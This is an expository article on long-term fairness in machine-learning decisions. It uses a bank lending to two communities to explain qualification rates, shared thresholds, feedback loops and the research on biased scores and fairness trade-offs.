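# Equal qualification rates as a standard of long-term fairness under a shared classifier, and what keeps the rates apart

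## What do "qualified", "shared classifier" and "long-term fairness" mean here?

Long-term fairness, a topic in machine learning and economics, concerns how an institution's repeated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a college place, affect different groups of people. Most research on fair machine learning compares the treatment of groups at one moment, on one fixed dataset. Research on long-term fairness follows the groups over many rounds, because a loan or a job can change a person's prospects of repaying or performing well the next time. Several researchers in this field call a decision process fair in the long term if the same share of each group ends up qualified.

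### A bank and two communities

Raab and Liu (2021) explain their model in *Unintended Selection* with the example of a regional bank that offers one standard loan to several isolated communities, where everybody applies. The example here needs only two communities of equal size, called Ashby and Barton.

A person is qualified if they would repay the loan in full. A community's qualification rate, s, is the share of its people who are qualified. The qualification gap is the difference between two communities' rates. Suppose s is 0.6 in Ashby and 0.3 in Barton, so the gap is 0.3.

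Someone the bank turns away still counts as qualified if they would have repaid, although the bank never finds out. In lending and hiring, only a positive decision reveals the outcome, a problem that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies. "Qualified" does not refer to merit or inborn ability. The bank example descends from the labour-market model in Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), where a worker is qualified if they can perform satisfactorily in the more demanding of two jobs. Workers in that model have to invest beforehand to become qualified, for example by working hard at school or picking up good work habits, and the cost varies from person to person. The field does not use the term uniformly. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses "qualification" for the probability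 that a person from a given group with a given credit score will repay.

The bank cannot see who is qualified, only a feature, in this case a credit score. In one of Raab and Liu's simulations, the scores of qualified people follow a bell curve centred on 1 and those of unqualified people a bell curve centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1 (the units are arbitrary). The curves overlap, so some people who would default outscore some who would repay. Both curves are the same in Ashby as in Barton. This follows from the same-features assumption, which is that qualified people's features follow the same distribution in every group, and so do unqualified people's. Coate and Loury made the same assumption about the test or interview result that an employer sees. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues,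 2019) does not make this assumption. It allows equally qualified people from different groups to have different features, such as recommendation letters that describe competent men and women in different terms.

A classifier is a rule that turns features into a yes or a no. The bank's rule is to lend to everyone who scores above a threshold φ and refuse the rest. The classifier is shared if the bank uses the same φ in both communities and ignores where an applicant lives.

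Profit determines where φ lies. With the payoffs from the same simulation, lending to someone who repays leaves the bank 1.25 units better off than refusing them, and lending to someone who defaults leaves it 1 unit worse off. The bank therefore breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 1 / (1.25 + 1), about 44%, and it puts φ at the score where the chance is exactly that. The chance depends on the score, but also on how common qualified people are among all applicants. Let s̄ stand for that overall rate, here 0.45, and let q₁ and q₀ be the heights of the curves for qualified and unqualified people. The threshold then satisfies

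q₁(φ) / q₀(φ) = (1 / 1.25) × (1 − s̄) / s̄

which gives φ ≈ −0.01, almost midway between the two curves.

The formula contains only the overall rate, although the bank could make better decisions if it also used addresses. An applicant at the threshold has about a 0.6 chance of repaying if they live in Ashby and about a 0.3 chance if they live in Barton, so a bank that could use addresses would set a higher threshold in Barton. Many models in this literature permit separate thresholds. Zhang, Tu and colleagues permit them in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) because separate thresholds can make the groups exactly equal on a chosen measure, and they argue that their qualitative conclusions also hold for a shared rule.

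### Judging a single round

At φ ≈ −0.01, the bank lends to 84% of the qualified people in each community (the true positive rate) and 16% of the unqualified people in each (the false positive rate). The common tests of fairness for one round of decisions combine these quantities in different ways.

Demographic parity requires the bank to accept every group at the same rate. The bank fails this requirement because it lends to 57% of Ashby and 37% of Barton, a difference that comes entirely from the different shares of qualified people in the two places. The bank meets both equal opportunity, which requires the true positive rate to be the same in every group, and equalised odds, which requires both the true and the false positive rate to be the same.

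In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, which they criticised for two reasons. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. And where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that accepts everyone who would repay and nobody else. In their loan example, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they come from. It places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default.

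One of these tests becomes a fairness constraint when a law or policy requires the bank to meet it in every round, and the bank maximises profit within that limit.

### The loop

All of this describes one round of lending, but loans also affect later rounds. In the lending example in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), a borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls if they default, so the bank's decisions help determine the scores of its future applicants.

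A round starts with the bank's decisions at the current threshold. The models differ most in how people then respond. In Coate and Loury's model, people weigh the cost of becoming qualified against the improvement in their chances. In Raab and Liu's, they copy neighbours who seem to be doing well. Zhang and colleagues assign a probability to each case without specifying people's reasons. A qualified person whom the bank accepts stays qualified with one probability, and a qualified person whom it rejects stays qualified with another. Unqualified people become qualified with probabilities that also depend on the bank's decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a loan could raise its recipient's chance of being qualified by providing better resources, or lower it by weakening the motivation to become or stay qualified.

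The responses move the qualification rates. Whatever the mechanism, the arithmetic is the same. If a share r of a community's qualified people remain qualified, and a share u of its unqualified people become qualified, the next rate is

s(t+1) = r × s(t) + u × (1 − s(t))

where r and u may depend on the bank's threshold and may change from round to round.

The bank then retrains by re-estimating the link between scores and repayment on the new population and adjusting φ. Suppose the qualification rates have moved to 0.64 in Ashby and 0.36 in Barton. The overall rate is now 0.5, so the formula gives a threshold of about −0.11, and the bank lends to 87% of qualified and 19% of unqualified applicants. People respond to these odds in the next round.

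The bank in these models usually maximises the current round's profit and does not try to steer the population. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, defend this assumption by arguing that institutions are rarely, if ever, aware of the dynamics they set in motion.

The same paper notes that the people in one round need not be the people in the next. A college's admission policy influences next year's applicants, and the students it has just rejected may never apply again. The paper also notes that a rate can change without any change in society, if the policy affects only who applies. In the lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), for example, a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying. Barton's applicants could therefore become more or less qualified on average while Barton itself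 stayed the same. When Mouzannar and colleagues discuss equality between groups, they assume that the groups themselves have changed. In the bank example everybody applies, so a change in a group's rate always reflects a change in the group.

### Equilibrium and stability

The loop is at equilibrium when the qualification rates no longer change from round to round, though individuals may still become qualified or lapse. Suppose s is 0.6, and in each round 10% of Ashby's qualified people lapse and 15% of its unqualified people become qualified. Then out of every 100 residents, six lapse and six become qualified, so s stays at 0.6. The loop is at equilibrium only if Barton's rate is steady too.

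Performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter what they predict, has a related idea. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the population that the model induces returns the same model. For the bank, this would mean that the threshold φ stays the same. Steady qualification rates guarantee a steady φ, but φ could in principle stay steady while the rates change. It depends only on the overall rate, so a rise in Ashby could cancel a fall in Barton.

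Whether an equilibrium would last outside a model depends on its stability. For example, a factory closure in Barton might lower the qualification rate there by two points. If the loop brings the rate back, the equilibrium is stable against that shock. If the drop leads to further drops, it is unstable. If the rate stays where the shock left it, the equilibrium is neutrally stable. Liu, Wilson and colleagues call an equilibrium locally stable if the loop returns to it from every starting point in some neighbourhood. Raab and Liu examine the same property by using a linear approximation of the loop near the equilibrium to calculate whether a small displacement grows or shrinks. Their bank acts in separate rounds, so a correction must be both in the right direction and small enough that the rates do not overshoot by more each time.

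### Fair rounds and fair states

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds each test a single round of decisions, so one can apply them to the bank's decisions this year without knowing anything about next year. Raab and Liu call standards of this type "normative present fairness". Whether a bank meets them is a separate question from where the loop leads. Depending on how people respond, a bank might pass equalised odds every year while Ashby's and Barton's qualification rates stay far apart, or fail it every year while the rates converge. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies long-term unfairness that arises from randomness and network effects even when each short-term decision is fair, efficient and meritocratic.

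For Raab and Liu, long-term fairness is the disappearance of the qualification gap over time. They adopt this standard because, under a shared classifier and the same-features assumption, unequal qualification rates are the only source of unequal outcomes between groups. Mouzannar and colleagues had earlier given the idea a formal definition under the name "social equality". A policy is equalising if, for every pair of starting rates,

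|s_A(t) − s_B(t)| → 0 as t → ∞

where A and B are the two groups. The words "for every pair of starting rates" make this demanding. It would not be enough for Ashby and Barton to converge from 0.6 and 0.3; they would have to converge from 0.9 and 0.1 as well. In other respects the condition is loose. It sets no deadline, it permits the gap to widen for a while, and two communities that both settle at 0.1 satisfy it just as well as two that settle at 0.9. With more than two groups, every gap has to vanish.

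*Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) reports that research on social dynamics often characterises equality between groups as equal average qualification, which means equal qualification rates when a person is either qualified or not. Liu, Wilson and colleagues call this "balance" and use it to compare equilibria, along with stability, the level of each group's rate and the institution's profit. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) use "long-term fairness" more broadly in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, as an umbrella term for a family of notions.

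### Where the question comes from

Coate and Loury trace the statistical theory of discrimination to Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. Phelps assumed that employers have noisier measures of productivity for minority workers. Arrow did not need this assumption. If workers choose how much to invest in their skills, an employer's low opinion of a group can lead its members to invest less, which makes the opinion true. In 1993 Coate and Loury moved the theory from wages to job assignment and asked whether affirmative action, in the form of equal assignment rates, would eliminate negative stereotypes. Machine-learning researchers started with fairness tests for a single round of decisions. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, joined the two traditions by adding a fairness constraint on entry-level hiring to a dynamic model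 of workers and firms. In 2018 Liu, Dean and colleagues studied the question using classifiers and credit scores, with a single step of feedback, and Mouzannar and colleagues extended the horizon to indefinitely many rounds. The models of Zhang, Raab and their co-authors followed within three years. In 2026 Palit and colleagues simulate a lender that learns while its applicants' wealth and willingness to apply change, and Valdrighi and colleagues compare lending policies by the populations they produce.

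## When do gaps in outcomes come down to gaps in qualification rates?

The argument for equal qualification rates starts from a short calculation about whom the bank accepts. Write T for the true positive rate of its rule and F for the false positive rate. A community's acceptance rate, a, is the share of residents who are qualified and get a loan plus the share who are unqualified and get one:

a = s × T + (1 − s) × F

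This rearranges to a = F + s × (T − F). With a shared classifier and the same-features assumption, T and F take the same values in Ashby as in Barton, so subtracting one acceptance rate from the other leaves

a_A − a_B = (s_A − s_B) × (T − F)

The acceptance gap is therefore the qualification gap multiplied by T − F. As long as the bank accepts some people and refuses others, T is larger than F, so the acceptance gap is zero only if the qualification gap is zero.

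In the bank example, the credit scores have curves centred on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the threshold is fixed at 0, so T is still about 0.84 and F about 0.16. If Ashby's qualification rate stays at 0.6 and Barton's falls to 0.2, the bank accepts 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 57%, of Ashby and 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 30%, of Barton. The difference of 27 percentage points is the qualification gap of 0.4 times T − F, which is 0.68.

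Other outcomes also differ between the two communities only because s differs. Among the people who get loans, 11% default in Ashby and 43% in Barton. Of all residents, 10% in Ashby and 3% in Barton would have repaid but get no loan.

The shared threshold and the shared curves also explain why the bank meets equalised odds. T is the area under the qualified curve to the right of the threshold, so two communities with the same curve and the same threshold have the same T, and likewise for F. Raab and Liu prove the converse as well, so under the same-features assumption equal thresholds are both necessary and sufficient for equalised odds. If the bank set a higher threshold in Barton, for example, it would cut off more of the same curve, and T would be lower there than in Ashby. An auditor who checked only for equalised odds would pass this bank whether the qualification rates were 0.6 and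 0.2 or 0.4 and 0.4.

### The word "cause"

Raab and Liu write that unequal qualification rates "cause" the statistical disparities between groups. The word is reasonable within the model, because if Barton's rate rose to Ashby's and nothing else changed, the acceptance gap would disappear. But the size of the gap also depends on T − F, which reflects how informative the scores are and where the bank sets its threshold. The table keeps the qualification rates at 0.6 and 0.2 and varies the rest.

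| Centres of the two curves | Threshold | T − F | Ashby accepted | Barton accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 38 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.68 | 57% | 30% | 27 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 54% | 39% | 15 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.48 | 31% | 12% | 19 |

A bank with more accurate scores produces a wider acceptance gap between the same two communities, and a bank that accepted people at random would produce none. A shrinking acceptance gap is therefore weak evidence that qualification rates are converging, since the bank's data may have got worse. A stricter threshold can also narrow the gap in percentage points while widening it in relative terms. The bank accepts people from Ashby at 1.9 times the rate for Barton when the threshold is 0, and at 2.6 times the rate when it is 1.

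The identity doesn't explain why Barton's qualification rate is lower in the first place. Raab and Liu attribute the persistence of the gap to the bank's policy, which affects qualification rates and, through them, outcomes. Outside the model, there are many other possible causes. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had a payment at least 90 days overdue in the previous four years. Differences in income and wealth accounted for at most 10–35% of such gaps between groups. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers attributed at least half of the variation between hometowns to where people grew up. They treat the extension of this result to the racial gap as suggestive. These findings are compatible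 with the identity, but someone who wanted to close the gap would need to know about them.

### Scores that favour one group

Everything so far depends on T and F being the same in both communities. If they differ, the acceptance gap has two more terms:

a_A − a_B = (s_A − s_B) × (T_B − F_B) + s_A × (T_A − T_B) + (1 − s_A) × (F_A − F_B)

The extra terms measure how differently the bank's rule treats qualified people in the two places, and how differently it treats unqualified people. They can produce an acceptance gap when the qualification rates are equal, or cancel the gap that unequal rates would otherwise cause.

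*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for medical images. A disease may be more common in one group, which corresponds to a difference in s. The same disease may look different on the scans of different groups, for example because clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later. Doctors may also diagnose one group by different criteria, so the records are not comparable. Jones and colleagues warn that these problems can look alike in a dataset but need different remedies.

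In the bank example, a gap caused by unfair scores can look much like one caused by different qualification rates. Suppose Ashby and Barton both have a qualification rate of 0.6, but everyone in Barton scores one point lower than an equally qualified person in Ashby, perhaps because the score rewards long relationships with banks that never opened a branch in Barton. With the threshold at 0, the bank now accepts 50% of Barton's qualified people and 2% of its unqualified people. Overall, it accepts 31% of people in Barton and 57% in Ashby, almost the same rates as when Barton's qualification rate was 0.2 and the scores were fair. Raising Barton's qualification rate could not close this gap, because even if everyone there were qualified, the bank would accept only half of them, still a smaller share than in Ashby.

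Repayment data would help tell the two situations apart. If the scores are fair and the qualification rate is 0.2, 43% of Barton's borrowers default, compared with only 3% if the scores are biased and the rate is 0.6.

Whether real credit scores satisfy the same-features assumption is therefore partly a question for data. The assumption has a testable consequence. For a person with score x, the odds of repaying are

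(q₁(x) / q₀(x)) × s / (1 − s)

where q₁ and q₀ are again the heights of the two curves. If the curves are the same in both groups, people from the group with the lower s must default more often than others with the same score. Bakker and colleagues find a pattern of this kind. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind on some payment in the next four years. The company behind the score, VantageScore, had reported no racial bias in 2022, but it had inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and found that the inference was the main reason for the disagreement.

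The difference at a score of 650 fits the same-features assumption when taken alone, but a second comparison does not. The abstract of an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black people and people from low-income families received lower scores than others with the same later repayment behaviour. Under the assumption, people with the same repayment behaviour should have had the same distribution of scores, regardless of race or family income.

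A rough calculation also suggests this. The figures for a score of 650 imply that the odds of avoiding a serious delinquency were about 1.8 times as high for White people as for Black people. The figures for everybody at age 30 imply that they were about 4.8 times as high. If the curves were the same in both groups, the two ratios would be equal. The comparison is loose because the ages and periods do not match, but the discrepancy is large.

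The same-features assumption probably doesn't hold for commercial scores, because lenders usually want a score to imply the same chance of repayment whoever has it. The formula shows that when qualification rates are unequal, this is possible only if q₁/q₀ differs between the groups. A score that is well calibrated for each group (its predicted repayment rates match the actual ones) therefore violates the assumption, unless the qualification rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. This is why the earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* concludes that only smaller differences in delinquency itself can remove both kinds of bias.

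### Scores that are noisier for one group

A score can be right on average for both communities and still be less reliable in one of them. Suppose both have a qualification rate of 0.6 and the curves keep their centres, but the standard deviation is 2 in Barton. At a threshold of 0, the bank refuses 31% of qualified people in Barton and 16% in Ashby. The overall acceptance rates are still close, at 54% in Barton and 57% in Ashby, because the bank also accepts more of Barton's unqualified people by mistake. At a threshold of 1, the bank accepts more people in Barton, 36% compared with 31% in Ashby. The bank makes more mistakes in Barton at both thresholds, but whether the noise lowers or raises Barton's acceptance rate depends on the threshold.

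Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in the US mortgage market, using credit files for 50 million people and inferring minority status from names and addresses. Because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. They measured the score's quality by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

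Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files accounted for roughly half of the difference in AUC between minority and majority applicants. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file, against 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and the share of people with only one or two accounts was about twice as high among minorities. Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the cause was a scoring formula fitted mainly to the majority. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, first jointly and then separately for each group, and found that separate models made almost no difference.

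They then estimated a model of a mortgage lender in which the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half, without changing anyone's underlying risk of default. This seriously weakens the idea that outcome gaps come down to qualification gaps. But the estimate does not apply directly to the bank in the identity, because the lender in Blattner and Nelson's model knows how noisy each group's scores are and adjusts for it, which a shared classifier cannot do.

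Earlier lending may also cause the noise. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who have had less access to credit later have less informative files. Raab and Liu leave out this effect by holding the two curves fixed over time. If refusals make future scores noisier, the same-features assumption could be true when the bank opens but false some years later, and the further long-run effects would depend on how people respond.

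### Records that mismeasure the outcome

The bank uses its records to learn what a good borrower looks like, and an auditor uses the same records to estimate qualification rates. Suppose again that both communities have a true qualification rate of 0.6 and that their scores follow the same curves. A debt collector in Barton files its reports late, so a third of the people there who repay are recorded as defaulters, whatever their score. For simplicity, assume the records cover everyone, including the people the bank refuses.

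The bank keeps its threshold at 0 and accepts 57% of each community. The auditor, however, calculates a qualification rate of 0.4 for Barton and so finds a gap of 0.2 that does not exist. The auditor also finds that the bank accepts 39% of "unqualified" people in Barton but only 16% in Ashby, because many of those in Barton are in fact good borrowers. The bank therefore appears to violate equalised odds in Barton's favour. Requiring it to equalise the false positive rates would push it to refuse more creditworthy people in Barton.

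In the best-known field case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software did not use race, so in that respect it was a shared classifier. "Qualified" here means sick enough to need that care, but the developers had trained the software to predict a patient's medical costs. The study compared the software's scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

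The software looked fair when judged by costs, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues connect to barriers to care and to patients' experiences with doctors. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

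That simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, so no real algorithm could match it. The researchers' experiment with new algorithms, which they trained on the same patients, is a better guide to the effect of changing the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A version that predicted a combination of cost and health then reduced it by 86% on one measure.

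In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined a public, synthetic version of these data. They converted the software's score into a prediction of illness and sorted patients into "pockets" whose members' characteristics predict illness in similar ways. They detected no average error across all patients. In the sickest pockets, which held a third of the sample, the score predicted too little illness for both Black and White patients. Black patients were over-represented in those pockets, and the error also differed by race within them. The distinction matters for the identity because only the difference within pockets suggests that the score treats similar patients differently by race. The over-representation would produce a difference between the groups even if the score made the same error for everyone in a pocket.

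Giving a model more information about each person does not necessarily solve the problem. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict costs for the same synthetic patients. One used only current health, and the other added past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the model with less information selected more people with at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but including it led the fuller model to select more expensive patients and fewer sick ones. In the identity, T − F can rise for the recorded outcome while it falls for the outcome that matters.

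Fairness constraints that rely on the records have the same weakness. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, give the example of a hospital that enforces equalised odds using cost as its measure of need. The minority patients it selects could still be sicker than the selected majority patients. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which the recorded outcome was wrong for one group. Constraints that used this outcome failed to correct the disparities. Demographic parity, which does not use it, removed them completely when the error was uniform across the group, but the study describes this success as an artefact of that kind of error.

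It is less clear how far credit records have this problem. Blattner and Nelson suspected that the records miss defaults to payday lenders, which often do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan data did not reduce the difference in accuracy between groups. A separate problem is that many recorded delinquencies are not on loans. Among those that Bakker and colleagues count, the most common source by age 30 is unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills, with missed loan payments well behind. Someone who falls behind on a phone bill might still repay a bank loan, so the racial gap in these records need not equal the gap in qualification rates that a lender would face.

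## Why count equal qualification rates as fairness, and why not?

Suppose the bank's scores are fair and its records are accurate, so the whole acceptance gap comes from the qualification gap. That alone does not mean anyone ought to close the qualification gap. The bank could argue that it already treats equally qualified people alike, and that it did not make Barton less qualified than Ashby.

### Removing the cause of the gap

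With qualification rates of 0.6 in Ashby and 0.2 in Barton and a threshold of 0, the bank lends to 57% of Ashby's residents and 30% of Barton's. It could equalize these lending rates immediately by lowering the threshold to about −0.92 in Barton only. But then 66% of Barton's borrowers would default, compared with 11% of Ashby's, and the bank would still be choosing from communities whose qualification rates differ by 0.4.

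In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) use a similar example to argue that long-term fairness should be defined by the state people end up in, with the same distribution of features in every group, rather than by the rewards people collect along the way. Like Raab and Liu, they want to change the underlying gap, not only the decisions.

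Bernard Williams made a related argument much earlier, in *The Idea of Equality* (1962). He imagined a society with a prestigious warrior class that had always recruited from wealthy families. Reformers open it to anyone who does well in a contest of strength. The wealthy families still supply almost all the warriors, because everybody else is undernourished. The contest treats equally strong people equally, as the bank treats equally qualified people, but Williams thought this kind of equal opportunity was empty.

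The example makes a stronger case for feeding people than for requiring the same share of strong people among rich and poor, because the shares might still differ once everyone had enough to eat. The goal of removing unfair causes justifies equalising the rates only if little else keeps them apart. Raab and Liu build this assumption into their model, in which groups differ only in size and starting rates.

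### Fairness tests that conflict when the rates differ

A further argument concerns the tests for a single round. Write P for the share of borrowers who repay. Dividing the two parts of the acceptance rate, s × T and (1 − s) × F, gives the odds that a borrower repays:

P / (1 − P) = (s / (1 − s)) × (T / F)

If T and F are the same in both communities, P can be the same only if s is also the same or F is zero, which means the bank never lends to anyone who would default. With a threshold of 0, 89% of borrowers repay in Ashby and 57% in Barton. The bank could make these shares equal by changing T/F in one community, but that would violate equalised odds. If s differs and the people the bank refuses must also be equally likely to default in both communities, then T has to be 1 as well as F being zero, so the bank must predict perfectly.

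Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended. With those rates, by Chouldechova's equation, if the label is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

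Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. In the bank example, their three conditions are that a score of, say, 70% means a 70% chance of repaying in each group, that people who would repay have the same average score in each group, and that people who would default also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, which here means equal qualification rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

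If s is 0.4 in both Ashby and Barton, the conflict disappears. The bank accepts 43% of each community, 78% of borrowers repay in each, and the error rates match. But this also depends on the same-features assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues show only that when base rates are equal, at least one score meets all their conditions, a useless one that gives everybody the same number. A score that puts everyone in Barton a point too low would still fail those conditions, even with equal base rates.

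### Changing the population to escape the conflict

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that an institution whose decisions change the population could deliberately make base rates equal. This exception can otherwise look irrelevant, because a lender normally has to take the population as it is.

In Somerstep and colleagues' first model, an employer hires everyone whose interview result is above a threshold. Workers can raise their skills, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement. Somerstep and colleagues prove that if one group starts with lower skills, or faces a higher cost for the same improvement, a rule that ignores group membership can't make the groups equally productive. They also prove that any rule with equal error rates has to ignore group membership, so in that case the employer can have equal productivity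 or equal error rates, but not both.

The employer has more options in the second model, where workers have many skills but can improve only some of them. The employer chooses how much weight to give each skill in each group. The weights on improvable skills affect how much workers invest in them, while the weights on the other skills can change who gets hired without affecting investment. With enough skills of both kinds, the employer can make the groups equally productive and equalise their hiring rates, their error rates and the success of the people hired.

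The proof covers one kind of disadvantage at a time, although a numerical example combines lower skills with higher costs. The employer also has to know how workers will respond, a limitation Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge. "Equal treatment" in this model means equal rates of acceptance, error and success. The weights still differ between the groups, so a man and a woman with identical interview results could get different decisions. This complicates the suggestion by Somerstep and colleagues that technology companies might equalise the representation of men and women while treating both fairly.

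### One rule for everybody afterwards

The need for separate rules might be temporary, however. If r and u, the shares of qualified people who stay qualified and of unqualified people who become qualified, are the same in both communities, then

next gap = (r − u) × current gap

If the gap in qualification rates is zero, it stays zero. Raab and Liu prove the same for their own model under a shared classifier. But a bank that uses separate thresholds to meet demographic parity has to keep those thresholds as long as the qualification rates differ. Equal rates should therefore appeal to people who accept group-conscious measures only as a temporary remedy.

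This works only if r and u are the same in both communities. Suppose both have reached a qualification rate of 0.5, but 90% of qualified people stay qualified in Ashby and only 85% in Barton, perhaps because families there have less savings. After one round, the two rates differ by 2.5 percentage points. Groups that face different conditions would need continuing help, either from the bank or from someone who can change the conditions.

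### Levelling down

Equal rates can be equally low. This raises what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that anyone who cares only about equality has to welcome a change that creates it by making some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a government that achieves equal access to public housing by abolishing public housing.

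They argue that the problem is common in fair machine learning. When they enforced fairness tests with Fairlearn, a popular software toolkit, results improved for the worse-off group but worsened for the better-off group. This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate system that passes the test, and reversing borderline decisions in both groups tends to sacrifice less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way. A bank that had to equalise qualification rates at the lowest cost would be similarly tempted to let Ashby's rate fall, and some models of long-term fairness do reach equality this way.

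The usual defence is that few egalitarians care only about equality. Pluralists, who value both equality and welfare, can support closing the gap and still reject any method that lowers Ashby's rate without helping Barton. They could add a condition that neither community may end up less qualified than it would have been otherwise. This condition is easier to justify for creditworthiness than for houses or hospital beds, because creditworthiness lost in Ashby can't be transferred to Barton. But adding it makes equal rates only part of the standard.

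### Who decides what "qualified" means?

Raab and Liu interpret qualification as being in the public interest and assume that full repayment is desirable. But a lender's interest can differ from the public's. Someone might repay a loan at a very high interest rate and end up poorer, and the bank would still count that person as qualified. Qualification also depends on the loan the bank offers. Some people in Barton who would default on the standard loan might repay a smaller one, so offering smaller loans could raise Barton's qualification rate without anyone there changing.

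Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on the same definition of who is qualified, so replacing equal rates with either would not avoid the problem. Of the common tests, only demographic parity does without that definition. In lending, borrowers also often share the bank's interest in repayment, because a default damages their credit scores. But the definition matters more when the goal is long-term, because a government that aims for equal qualification rates uses it to change how people live, while an auditor who applies equalised odds uses it to judge the bank's decisions. The government therefore needs a better justification for the definition than the bank's profits.

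### The people who bear the cost

Eventual equality does not help people whom the bank refuses before then. Suppose the bank offers loans once a year with the threshold fixed at 0, and the qualification gap of 0.4 shrinks by a tenth every year. The acceptance gap starts at 27 percentage points and shrinks in proportion. The process counts as fair in the long run, even though Barton receives about 270 fewer loans per 100 residents than Ashby before the gap effectively closes.

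Somerstep and colleagues say they are concerned with the final state, not the steps before it. They also present equal rates as a mathematical version of algorithmic reparation, the idea that algorithms should help remedy historical injustice. This stretches the word "reparation", since the people who benefit from equal rates may not be the ones who lost out. A defender of equal rates could answer that compensation is a separate duty, and that a government which paid it without closing the gap would have to keep paying. That seems right, but if compensation is a separate duty, a fair final state doesn't make the whole process fair.

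People in Barton may also have to work harder to be accepted. The survey by Gohar and colleagues describes several measures of this. One, equal recourse, compares how far rejected people in each group are from the decision threshold on average. With qualification rates of 0.6 in Ashby and 0.2 in Barton and a threshold of 0, the average rejected person is 1.12 points below the threshold in Ashby and 1.25 in Barton. Equal qualification rates would make these distances equal.

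A point may still be harder to gain in one place than in the other. If people in Barton have to give up twice as much for the same improvement, equal rates hide a large difference in sacrifice. The economist John Roemer holds that people who make the same effort should have the same prospects whatever their circumstances, but Barton's residents would have worse prospects for the same effort.

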